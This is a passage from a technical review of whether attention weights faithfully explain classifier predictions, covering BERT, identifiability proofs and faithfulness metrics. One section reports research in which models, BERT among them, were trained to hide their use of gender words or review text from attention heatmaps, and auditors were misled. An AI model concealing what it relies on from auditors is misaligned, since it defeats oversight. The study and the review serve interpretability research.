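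| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
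| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A tau of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent for random rankings. Every mean correlation in the study was below 0.5 with the BiLSTM, but with the averaging encoder, the correlation with gradients was at least 0.65 on every task except CNN and SNLI. This contrast suggests that the low correlations come from the encoder mixing the words rather than from attention itself.

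Kendall's tau may understate how well attention agrees with other measures of word importance, because a long text contains many irrelevant words and their arbitrary order lowers the score. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, tau was more than 0.2 higher for that pair than for attention and leave-one-out. They don't rule out that attention agrees well with the other measures on the top few words.

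It is harder to say whether gradients and leave-one-out are the right standard. Jain and Wallace don't treat them as ground truth, and they admit that any threshold for a good enough correlation is subjective. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), their main critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter, nevertheless found this part of the study convincing.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, cites a 2021 study by Neely and others that found only slight agreement among LIME, versions of SHAP and other established methods. Neely's group concluded that researchers should not judge an explanation by whether it agrees with others.

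That conclusion only partly defends attention. Whichever method is the right standard, a correlation of 0.3 with leave-one-out means attention is a poor guide to how the prediction changes when a word is removed.

### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept a text's hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They first shuffled the weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally received a large share of the attention.

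They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but gave almost the same prediction. For each text, the search looks for *k* alternative sets of weights α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ that maximise

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + (1/(k(k − 1))) Σᵢ<ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ(α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(α̂)) ≤ ε for every *i*

Here α̂ is the original set of weights and ŷ(α) is the output with weights α. The first sum increases with distance from the original weights, and the second increases with variety among the alternatives. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 0.69. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities. For a positive/negative classifier, it is the change in the probability of "positive". The limit ε was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering.

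In one negative film review containing the words "what a waste of time", the original weights highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead. The classifier gave the review a score of 0.01 with either set, and shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that highlights either one is misleading.

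The formula for *p* shows how this can happen. The weights affect the prediction only through the weighted average of the scores θ · hₜ, one for each hidden state. Suppose the BiLSTM has spread the review's negative tone so widely that three hidden states score −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any set of weights on these three then gives a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. With an encoder whose hidden states each represent mainly their own word, "waste" might score −9 and all the other words, including "was", 0. If "waste" had a weight of 0.5, moving all of it to "was" would raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.5.

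Other studies support this account. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes work by Mohankumar and others, who found that the hidden states of such networks are very similar to one another. When they trained a network to have more varied hidden states, removing those with high attention weights changed the predicted label more easily.

The condition held in some cases. When the classifier had concluded that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the record point clearly to the disease, and that the prediction depends on the network attending to them. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that randomly shuffling the weights had a considerable effect on the CNN questions, where the network chooses among many possible answers. Bibal and colleagues therefore overstate the original result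 when they summarise it as no change in prediction except in rare cases. Jain and Wallace themselves write that alternative weights "often have modest effects".

How much the attention weights matter also depends on the task. Bibal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Vashishth and others, who found that altering the weights made models significantly worse at translating and at comparing two sentences. In these tasks, a model uses attention to relate one text to another. A film-review classifier processes only one text and can work with almost any weights, so it may be an unusually unfavourable test of attention.

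### Removing the most heavily weighted parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They checked only whether attention weights rank the hidden states, not the original words, by their importance to the classifier. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and recorded whether the predicted label changed. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero and the classifier might respond to an input unlike those in its training data.

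The models sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible labels. Some models attended to words and others to whole sentences. In the sentence models with a recurrent encoder, removing the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither removal changed the predicted label, probably in part because reviews are repetitive.

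Serrano and Smith therefore removed several weights, starting with the top of a ranking, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In this invented example, the classifier predicts "positive" when the total is above zero:

| Sentence | Attention weight | Score for "positive" | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 |

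The total is 0.50, so the prediction is "positive". Removing A, which has the highest weight, and rescaling the others raises the total to 0.80. The label changes only when B is removed too. Removing B alone is enough to change the label, since the total falls to −0.14. A ranking by gradient puts B first, because raising the weight on B increases the output most.

Serrano and Smith compared ranking weights by attention with three other rankings: random order, the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. Removing weights in order of attention usually changed the label with fewer removals than random order. But in 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for over half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where gradients did better outnumbered those where attention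 did better by at least 1.6 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often helped a little more, as it did later for Grad-SAM on BERT.

The result again depended on how much the encoder mixed information between words. Models with a recurrent encoder often kept their prediction until most of the words had been removed. The prediction changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder and sooner still with no encoder, in which case attention did about as well as gradients or better.

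The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because both gradients and the test measure the effect on the predicted label. Serrano and Smith note that a high attention weight might mark a hidden state that counts strongly for another label. They also warn that networks with several heads, or with self-attention like BERT's, could behave differently. They conclude that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

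### Four tests of attention in the dispute

Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute what Jain and Wallace inferred from the alternative weights, for two reasons. First, the component that computes the attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network. Replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, creates a combination that no trained network has been shown to produce. Second, they hold that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so finding another does not make the first false.

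The first objection is a good reason not to treat the weights on "was" as a rival explanation, because the network never used them. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that such weights might be unlikely under the attention component. But a heatmap that highlights "waste" suggests that the high weight there mattered. Changing the weights by hand is a reasonable way to check that, and for this review the output barely depended on the high weight.

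Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own and ran them on the classification tasks, using a BiLSTM.

"Attention is not not Explanation" retrained each network with the same fixed weight on every word. On AG News, which separates world news from business news, the F1 score was 0.960 with these uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On 20 Newsgroups, it was 0.934 with uniform weights and 0.942 with learned ones. The paper dropped both datasets on the grounds that attention can't be an explanation if the network doesn't need it. This doesn't quite follow, since a network may come to rely on learned weights even if another network could do without them. But the result does mean that shuffling weights on these tasks reveals little about attention in general.

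Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more networks with different random seeds to see how much attention weights vary from the seed alone. On film-review sentences, the weights were surprisingly similar across seeds. On records of patients without diabetes, they varied a lot, so Jain and Wallace's very different weights for such records are less remarkable than they first appear.

**An adversary trained on the whole dataset.** Instead of searching for new weights for each text, they trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. Its training minimised

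TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where *a* marks the adversary and *b* the original network. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. The adversary has to compute its weights with one set of parameters for all texts, which leaves it much less freedom than a separate search for each text.

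On full film reviews (IMDb), the attention weights of such adversaries could still differ greatly from the original ones. One adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905 against 0.902 for the original network. On the diabetes records, an adversary with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original score of 0.775, but one with a divergence of 0.646 scored only 0.690. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that, on some tasks, a network can attend very differently and predict equally well. The first objection doesn't apply to these adversaries, because they computed their own weights. But the separate searches exaggerated the effect, because they found even larger differences in attention for the same change in prediction.

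Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the difference with a review that contains the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The separate search put all the attention on one arbitrary word. The trained adversary could not shift its weights that far, and it still gave several words a weight above 0.1.

**Weights as a guide for a simpler network.** They took the attention weights from a trained network, froze them and used them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, the simpler network should do well. The table gives F1 scores, with the BiLSTM's own scores in the first two rows:

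| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences (SST) | Full reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simpler network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simpler network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simpler network, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
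| Simpler network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network scored higher on all four tasks with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. On full reviews, the BiLSTM's weights raised its score to 0.905, slightly above the BiLSTM's own 0.902. The adversary's weights gave only 0.700, worse than uniform weights. On Anemia, however, the adversary's weights did about as well as the BiLSTM's, scoring 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset's large share of positive examples and to a few highly predictive words, which kept the adversary's weights closer to the original ones.

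This is the best evidence in the dispute that ordinary attention weights contain information about the words themselves, but it doesn't establish that the weights are faithful. The test measures whether the highlighted words are useful to a different network, and a word can be useful there even if the BiLSTM predicted the label from something else. The adversary's weights may also describe the adversary correctly. If its encoder has moved the evidence to the hidden state at "was", attending to "was" makes sense for the adversary, even though the word doesn't help a network that sees only the word.

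A later study, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022), is consistent with this reading. It grouped hidden states by attention rank across all the texts in a dataset and tested whether higher ranks had more mutual information with the output, meaning that knowing one reduced uncertainty about the other by more. The rank correlation averaged 0.92 for a BiLSTM with additive attention, the type used in the main experiments of 2019. It fell by no more than 0.09 for adversaries trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, so even networks trained to attend elsewhere tended to attend to informative hidden states.

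Serrano and Smith took a less favourable view of the link between attention and hidden states, but the two studies measured different things. A correlation across the average ranks in a dataset can be high even if the ranking is wrong for many individual texts, and a heatmap explains an individual text. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis does not connect the hidden states to the input words. The correlation also varied with the type of attention, averaging only 0.45 over all encoders for scaled dot-product attention, the type BERT's heads use, compared with 0.80 for additive attention.

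Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that alternative weights exist for some tasks, and concede that this should give pause to anyone who wants the one true account of how a network links its inputs to its outputs. Although their title suggests a broader claim, they argue only that the 2019 experiments don't rule out attention as an explanation, and that researchers should test it separately for each model and task.

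### Training a model to hide what it uses

The previous tests changed which words the adversarial models attended to, but did not target particular words. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to give almost no attention to words that an auditor might object to, such as "he" and "she", while keeping their accuracy. The models included BERT-base, so this is one of the few early experiments in the dispute that bear directly on BERT.

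They chose tasks in which a model needs the hidden words to do well. In one, it had to tell physicians from surgeons in short biographies, using data in which most surgeons were men and most physicians women. In another, they added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and hid the attention to the review itself. These are BERT's results, in percent, where attention means the average share that [CLS] gave to the chosen words:

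| Task and chosen words | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: attention | Trained to hide: accuracy | Trained to hide: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon: gender words | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | under 0.001 |
| Gender of a biography's subject: pronouns | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | under 0.001 |
| Film sentiment: the whole review | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.6 | under 0.001 |
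| University admission: rank and percentile | 68.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 | 75.2 | under 0.01 |

The film-review result is the clearest because BERT could only guess without the review. The model that scored 90.6 percent must therefore have used the review, even though a heatmap would have shown all the attention on the Wikipedia sentence. The gender words in the first task matter less, adding about two percentage points of accuracy.

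Information from the chosen words could have leaked into neighbouring ones, in which case the heatmap would be right about the positions and wrong only about the words. The researchers ruled this out in BERT by preventing the chosen words and the other words from attending to each other in any layer. Only [CLS] could attend to both groups. An auditor might also check each head separately instead of averaging them. When the researchers trained BERT to reduce the highest attention that any head gave the chosen words, that figure fell from 96.2 percent to under 0.001 percent on the film reviews, and accuracy was still 90.2 percent.

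Simpler models kept using the pronouns in two ways despite giving them little attention. The BiLSTM passed information to neighbouring hidden states before the attention layer. When the researchers set the weights on the pronouns to zero after training, it still identified the subject's gender correctly over 99 percent of the time. A model without an encoder could not pass information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50 percent. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that a tiny weight multiplied by a long vector still had an effect. Value norms would help to detect this second method, but attention weights alone do not. Hiding attention also reduced the simpler models' accuracy on the film reviews, with the BiLSTM falling from 76.9 to 61.0 percent.

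Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students biographies with attention heatmaps from BiLSTM models and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. With ordinary attention, the students answered yes for 66 percent of the examples. With the hidden attention, they answered yes for none, although the model was about as accurate and still used gender words. They rated the hidden-attention heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for ordinary attention and 1.00 for Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, which tended to put all its attention on one uninformative word. Three people are too few for precise figures. The study also did not establish how many predictions gender influenced, so even the 66 percent may be too high.

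These models matter for audits in which a company supplies both a classifier and its heatmaps. Low attention to gender words is then not evidence that the classifier ignores gender, but the auditor can mask or swap the words and see whether the predictions change. The models do not show that attention is misleading in a BERT classifier trained in the ordinary way, since nobody trained it to hide anything.

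### Why choose attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova think the dispute focuses on the wrong method. They observe that papers on attention as explanation often leave out who the explanation is for and what it should do. In most cases, they argue, the implied reader is a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most for a prediction. Gradients, relevance propagation and leave-one-out, which they group as saliency methods, exist for this purpose. They also find it odd that researchers check attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

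Their main technical argument is that saliency methods cover the whole calculation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes a single step, often after each word's representation has taken in information from other words. They also distinguish sensitivity, measured by the size of a gradient, from saliency, estimated by gradient × input. The output may be sensitive to changes at a position even if the actual word there contributes little.

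Gradients can fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose an output rises in step with an input *x* until *x* reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives a score of 0, even though the output would fall to 0 without *x*. Integrated gradients, another method that Bastings and Filippova describe, deals with this by averaging the gradient at *m* steps between a baseline *b* and the actual input:

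score = (x − b) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇f(b + (k/m)(x − b))

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, the full contribution. For BERT, the baseline could be a text made up of [MASK] tokens.

The usual practical defence of attention is that it is easy to extract and takes little compute. Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. This is convincing for a single prediction by BERT-base, since three forward passes' worth of arithmetic is very little. Integrated gradients takes more compute because it needs a backward pass for each of its *m* steps, but with *m* at, say, 50, it still takes far less than LIME with its default of 5,000 copies.

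They acknowledge that saliency methods have flaws. Masked texts may differ too much from those the model was trained on, some methods give unintuitive results, and a score for each word cannot fully explain a complicated network. They also think it is worth studying what attention heads do, and accept that attention may be useful to other readers and for other purposes. In one study they cite, people completed a task faster when the highlighted words came from attention that the researchers had trained on human choices.

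Bibal and colleagues give two reasons to keep working on attention. First, a model already learns attention weights to perform well, so it would be convenient if they could also explain its predictions without an additional tool. Second, the dispute has led researchers to develop more faithful versions of attention. Neither is a reason to prefer the raw weights of an existing BERT classifier to its gradients, so a developer who needs an explanation now has little reason to reject Bastings and Filippova's argument.

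### Facts and definitions

Several of the disagreements are empirical, and experiments have settled some of them for particular models. Networks that attend to very different words can predict equally well on IMDb reviews, but not on diabetes records. Attention ranks hidden states by importance less well than gradients do when the encoder mixes many words, and about equally well when it mixes none. Whether these findings hold for BERT is also an empirical question. BERT's self-attention is part of the encoder, and a proof that its weights need not be unique raises a problem the 2019 studies did not address.

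The two sides agree on more of the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations and found alternative weights themselves. The remaining disagreement is largely about what an explanation has to do.

One such disagreement is over whether an explanation must be unique. Jacovi and Goldberg trace it to different assumptions about reasoning. Jain and Wallace's test depends on the assumption that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so different explanations of the same decision count against a method. Wiegreffe and Pinter's use of an adversary depends more on the assumption that two models reason the same way if they make the same predictions. Neither assumption is safe, because retrained classifiers can reach the same prediction in different ways.

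Another point of dispute is whether an explanation has to be faithful at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers use "explanation" for any plausible account of a decision, as when people justify their own past actions. By that definition, the existence of other possible weights is no objection to using attention as an explanation, and the right test is to ask people whether the explanation is plausible. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely done this for attention. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020), a later summary for general readers, imagines a weather system that predicts rain because it has learned that the god of thunder is angry. That explanation would be faithful but not at all plausible, and the system's designer would badly need to know about it.

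Grimsley and others use a stricter definition of explanation that excludes attention weights. In a 2020 paper discussed by both Bibal and colleagues and Bastings and Filippova, they argue that a causal explanation requires changing one thing while everything else stays the same, which they consider impossible with attention weights because the weights depend on the rest of the network. Yet researchers do set weights by hand and measure the effect, and Kadem and Zheng describe how the field has moved towards interventions of this kind on whole heads. Whether such experiments count as causal depends on whether it is fair to compare the network's normal state with one it would never reach by itself.

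Much of the dispute over the word "explain" disappears when people state exactly what they are claiming. The claim that the attention layer gave its highest weight to the hidden state at "waste" follows directly from the computed weights. Testing whether the prediction would have been different without "waste" requires an experiment on the input, and testing whether readers find the highlighting convincing requires an experiment with readers.

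## Different attention weights with the same output in BERT

The 2019 searches for alternative attention weights used recurrent networks and allowed the prediction to change slightly. In BERT, a head can produce exactly the same output with different weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that this is generally possible in BERT-base for texts of more than 65 tokens. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

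### Changes that cancel out

Suppose a text has three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. With the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the head's output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.0. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) also give 2.0, although the middle token now has the lowest weight instead of the highest. The outer tokens' contribution rises by 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8, and the middle token's falls by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Any multiple of this change also cancels out, so the middle weight could be anywhere between 0 and 1 with the output still at 2.0.

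BERT-base's value vectors have 64 numbers, so a change has to cancel out in all 64 at once. The proof works out how many independent changes do this:

1. A head adds AT to the layer's output. A is the attention matrix, and T = EWᵛH has one row per token. E holds the incoming vectors, Wᵛ turns them into value vectors of 64 numbers, and H turns those back into vectors of 768.
2. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after discarding those that are combinations of others. A product cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so the rank of T is at most 64, however long the text.
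3. If the text has *n* tokens and *n* is above 64, some rows of T are therefore combinations of others. The changes ã to a row of weights for which ãT = 0 form a space of at least *n* − 64 dimensions, called the null space.
4. The new weights must still add up to 1, so the entries of ã must add up to 0. This leaves at least *n* − 65 dimensions.
5. The new weights must also be positive. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps every weight positive.

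Each row of weights can therefore change in at least 63 independent directions in a text of 128 tokens, and 447 in a text of 512, without changing the attention head's output. The rest of the network then receives the same vectors, so the prediction stays exactly the same.

The weights may be able to change only slightly without changing the output, because no weight can fall below zero. If a weight is 0.001 and a change would lower it by 0.1, only a hundredth of that change is possible. Most weights are small in a long text, and when one token has nearly all the attention, the weights may hardly be able to change at all. The proof shows that infinitely many sets of weights give the same output, but not that any of them would highlight different words.

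### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues split each row of attention weights into a part in the null space and a part orthogonal to it. The null-space part does not affect the output, so they call the orthogonal part effective attention.

In the example, both sets of weights have the effective attention (2/14) × (1, 2, 3) = (0.143, 0.286, 0.429), where 2 is the output and 14 is 1² + 2² + 3². These numbers also give an output of 2.0, but they add up to 0.857. The third token ranks first, although neither set weighted it above both other tokens. This can happen because effective attention depends only on the output and the value vectors. A heatmap of it therefore doesn't show where the head attended.

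Effective attention can also be negative. If the first value were −1, the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) would give an output of 2.0 and an effective attention of (−0.143, 0.286, 0.429). Brunner and colleagues considered a version whose weights must add up to 1, but that version would no longer exactly separate the part of the weights that affects the output from the part that doesn't. They also suggest that the signs may be informative.

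Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to compute it. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_k, each of length 1, that span the null space of a head's value matrix. The user then subtracts the part of each row *a* that lies along them:

a⊥ = a − Σⱼ (a · uⱼ) uⱼ

Doing this for all 144 heads roughly doubled BERT's running time, from 1 minute 41 seconds to 3 minutes 20 seconds on the SST-2 film-review test set. That is still far faster than LIME.

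Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in pre-trained BERT-base, using Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical in passages of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the passages got longer. Effective attention lacked raw attention's peaks on [SEP] in the middle layers and on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. This fits the "no-op" reading of attention to [SEP].

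The [SEP] peak may disappear in effective attention because the vectors at [SEP] are short, as Kobayashi and colleagues measured. A token with a value vector of zero always gets an effective weight of zero. But in a short text with no null space, effective attention keeps the whole [SEP] peak, even if the [SEP] vector is very short. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector accounts for short vectors in texts of any length.

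Effective attention can also reveal links that raw attention obscures. In one layer 4 head, raw attention went mostly to [CLS], [SEP] and nearby tokens. The highest effective weight between distant tokens linked the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away that referred to the same people as the verb's object. Brunner and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from this one example.

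Sun and Marasović ran a larger test on BERT-base, fine-tuned for five tasks. They sorted attention matrices into the five types Kovaleva and colleagues used. The share of "vertical" matrices, with stripes mostly on [CLS] and [SEP], fell from 27.9 to 5.1 percent on question-and-answer pairs and from 31.8 to 13.0 percent on possible paraphrases (the MRPC dataset). In the last layer, [SEP] and punctuation generally lost weight to nouns, verbs and pronouns, though [SEP] stayed dominant on film reviews. [CLS] kept its weight, unlike in the example from Brunner and colleagues.

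The large change on the paraphrases is hard to reconcile with the proof. The MRPC pairs that Brunner and colleagues used elsewhere in their study averaged 58 tokens, and raw and effective attention should usually be the same for pairs that short. Padding may explain the discrepancy, since Sun and Marasović define a text's length as the maximum input length, which they set to 128. If they included padding tokens in the calculation, the null space would contain changes that move weight onto padding, which BERT's mask forbids. Their figures may therefore overstate how much effective attention differs from raw attention in short texts.

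### Can queries and keys produce the alternatives?

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. The comparisons between queries and keys form a matrix QKᵀ, whose rank is also at most 64 because each query and key has 64 numbers. To check whether a head could produce a matrix of alternative weights *b*, they work backwards through softmax:

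zᵢⱼ = cᵢ + log bᵢⱼ

Each constant cᵢ can take any value, because adding the same number to every entry in a row doesn't change its softmax weights. If no choice of constants brings the rank of *z* down to 64 or less, no queries and keys can produce those weights.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on film reviews and built 1,000 random alternatives for each sampled review of 66 to 128 tokens. All the alternatives failed this check. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, had already proved that attention cannot produce some patterns when the vectors have fewer numbers than the text has tokens. In their smallest example, two tokens have the one-number inputs 1 and 0. The token with input 0 has a query of 0, so its comparisons are all 0 and it always splits its attention evenly.

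The objection rules out many alternatives, but a count of the unknowns suggests that many others remain. For *n* tokens, the queries and keys contain 128*n* numbers. Of these, 4,160 are redundant, because some changes to the queries and keys together, such as doubling every query and halving every key, leave the weights the same. Keeping the head's output fixed imposes 64*n* equations, which leaves about 64(*n* − 65) free directions:

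| Tokens | Free directions in one row | In the whole matrix | In the whole matrix, using only weights that queries and keys can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 63 | 8,064 | 4,032 |
| 512 | 447 | 228,864 | 28,608 |

Random alternatives would almost never fall in the smaller space, just as a random point in a room almost never lies on a sheet of paper. That every random alternative failed is therefore weak evidence that none can pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues present their conclusion as a postulate and accept that attention weights can still be non-unique.

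The objection is weakest in the last layer, where only the [CLS] row affects the prediction. Suitable queries and keys can produce any single row of positive weights, so the rank limit rules out no alternative weights for the [CLS] row, which is the one people read most often.

Low rank also restricts sparse attention patterns less than one might expect. In these patterns, each token attends to only a few others. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, 2021) shows that a head with fixed parameters can approximate any such pattern if its inputs change, using vectors whose size grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. In BERT, however, changing the inputs would also change the value vectors, so the result doesn't show that a sparse alternative would keep the same output.

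Bhardwaj and colleagues also designed a model with more identifiable weights. They gave each head value vectors of 512 numbers and added the heads' outputs together instead of joining them end to end. The null space stayed empty up to about 380 tokens. With keys of 64 numbers, the model reached 87.7 percent accuracy on film reviews, compared with 80.3 percent for the ordinary design. The design requires training a new model, so it doesn't help explain the predictions of an existing BERT classifier.

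### Weights that still add up to one

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that a faithful explanation must support the claim that the prediction would have been different with different weights. Non-unique weights undermine that claim. They also find negative weights hard to interpret, so they propose a different projection called efficient attention. It removes only changes to the weights that have no effect on the output and add up to 0.

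In the three-token example, this means removing any multiple of (1, −2, 1). Both sets of weights become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). These add up to 1 and still give an output of 2.0, but a reader can no longer tell from them that one set favoured the middle token and the other the outer two.

Naim and Asher also offer a proof that efficient attention is never negative, but the proof is wrong. With the same values and the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), efficient attention is (0.758, 0.333, −0.092). Their projection keeps the sum at 1 but can produce negative weights, so the result is not always a probability distribution.

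They tested the method on the kind of network that Wiegreffe and Pinter had used, not on BERT. Replacing the original weights with efficient ones changed the predictions by 0.02 to 0.03 (root mean square). They attribute this to calculation errors, since in theory the predictions shouldn't change. They also report that the original networks and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries have nearly the same efficient attention when the two make similar predictions. This isn't mathematically guaranteed, because two different attention outputs can lead to the same probability of "positive".

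### What non-unique weights mean for an explanation

The proof shows that nobody could recover a head's weights from its output alone in a long text. But explaining a BERT prediction doesn't require recovering them, because the software returns the weights the head computed. So alternative weights that give the same output are not competing explanations of what the head did, as Wiegreffe and Pinter argued for recurrent networks.

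Different weights that give the same output do count against saying that the head needed these particular weights to produce it. In the example, the middle token had a weight of 0.6, but it could have had a lower weight without changing the output. Moving 0.1 from the first token to the third, however, raises the output from 2.0 to 2.2. Anyone who claims that a high weight made a difference should therefore say what the weight would have been otherwise and where the rest of the attention would have gone.

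The result also applies to one text at a time. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) studies simpler networks that have one head per layer and consist only of attention. For almost all such networks, the outputs for all possible inputs determine the comparisons that go into softmax, so two of these networks that agree on every input must also have the same attention weights on every input. The exceptions include networks in which one layer makes all the token vectors identical, because any attention weights in later layers then give the same result.

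Konda leaves open the cases of multiple heads per layer and residual connections, and BERT has both. Recovering the weights in practice could also be extremely difficult. In a two-layer test with only one unknown parameter, random noise of about 0.00000016 in the output produced a typical error larger than the parameter itself.

Attention weights can be unique and still explain a prediction poorly. The film-review sentences in SST average 19 tokens, well below the length at which the non-uniqueness proof applies, yet BERT's rollout scores on them barely matched the effect of masking each word. Even when the weights are unique, swapping the weights of two tokens with nearly identical value vectors can have almost no effect on the output.

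## Testing attention scores against BERT's behaviour

If a heatmap is faithful, masking its darkest words should change the prediction more than masking other words. Researchers have tested this, and have also compared attention with other explanations, checked whether the highlighted words support the predicted label, and trained other models on those words. The results depend heavily on the test. LIME, for example, ranked first in one test of a BERT classifier and among the worst in another.

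### Removing or keeping the top words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures that many later studies use. If *f* is the probability of the predicted label, *x* is the text and *r* is the set of words that an explanation picks out, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the classifier loses confidence without the chosen words. It has low sufficiency, because those words alone are nearly enough for the prediction. Suppose a classifier gives "slow and lifeless film" a 0.92 probability of being negative (all the numbers here are invented):

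| Words chosen | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| lifeless | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| slow, lifeless | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

"Lifeless" is almost enough by itself for the prediction, but removing it changes the prediction little because "slow" is still there. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem with attention heads. If two heads do the same job, removing only one has little effect, so each looks unimportant. Choosing more words also tends to improve both scores, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of words. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens.

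They tested attention, gradients and LIME on classifiers that pass BERT's output through a recurrent network and then a single attention layer. The attention scores came from that added layer, not from BERT's own heads:

| Task | Comprehensiveness: attention | LIME | Random | Sufficiency: attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
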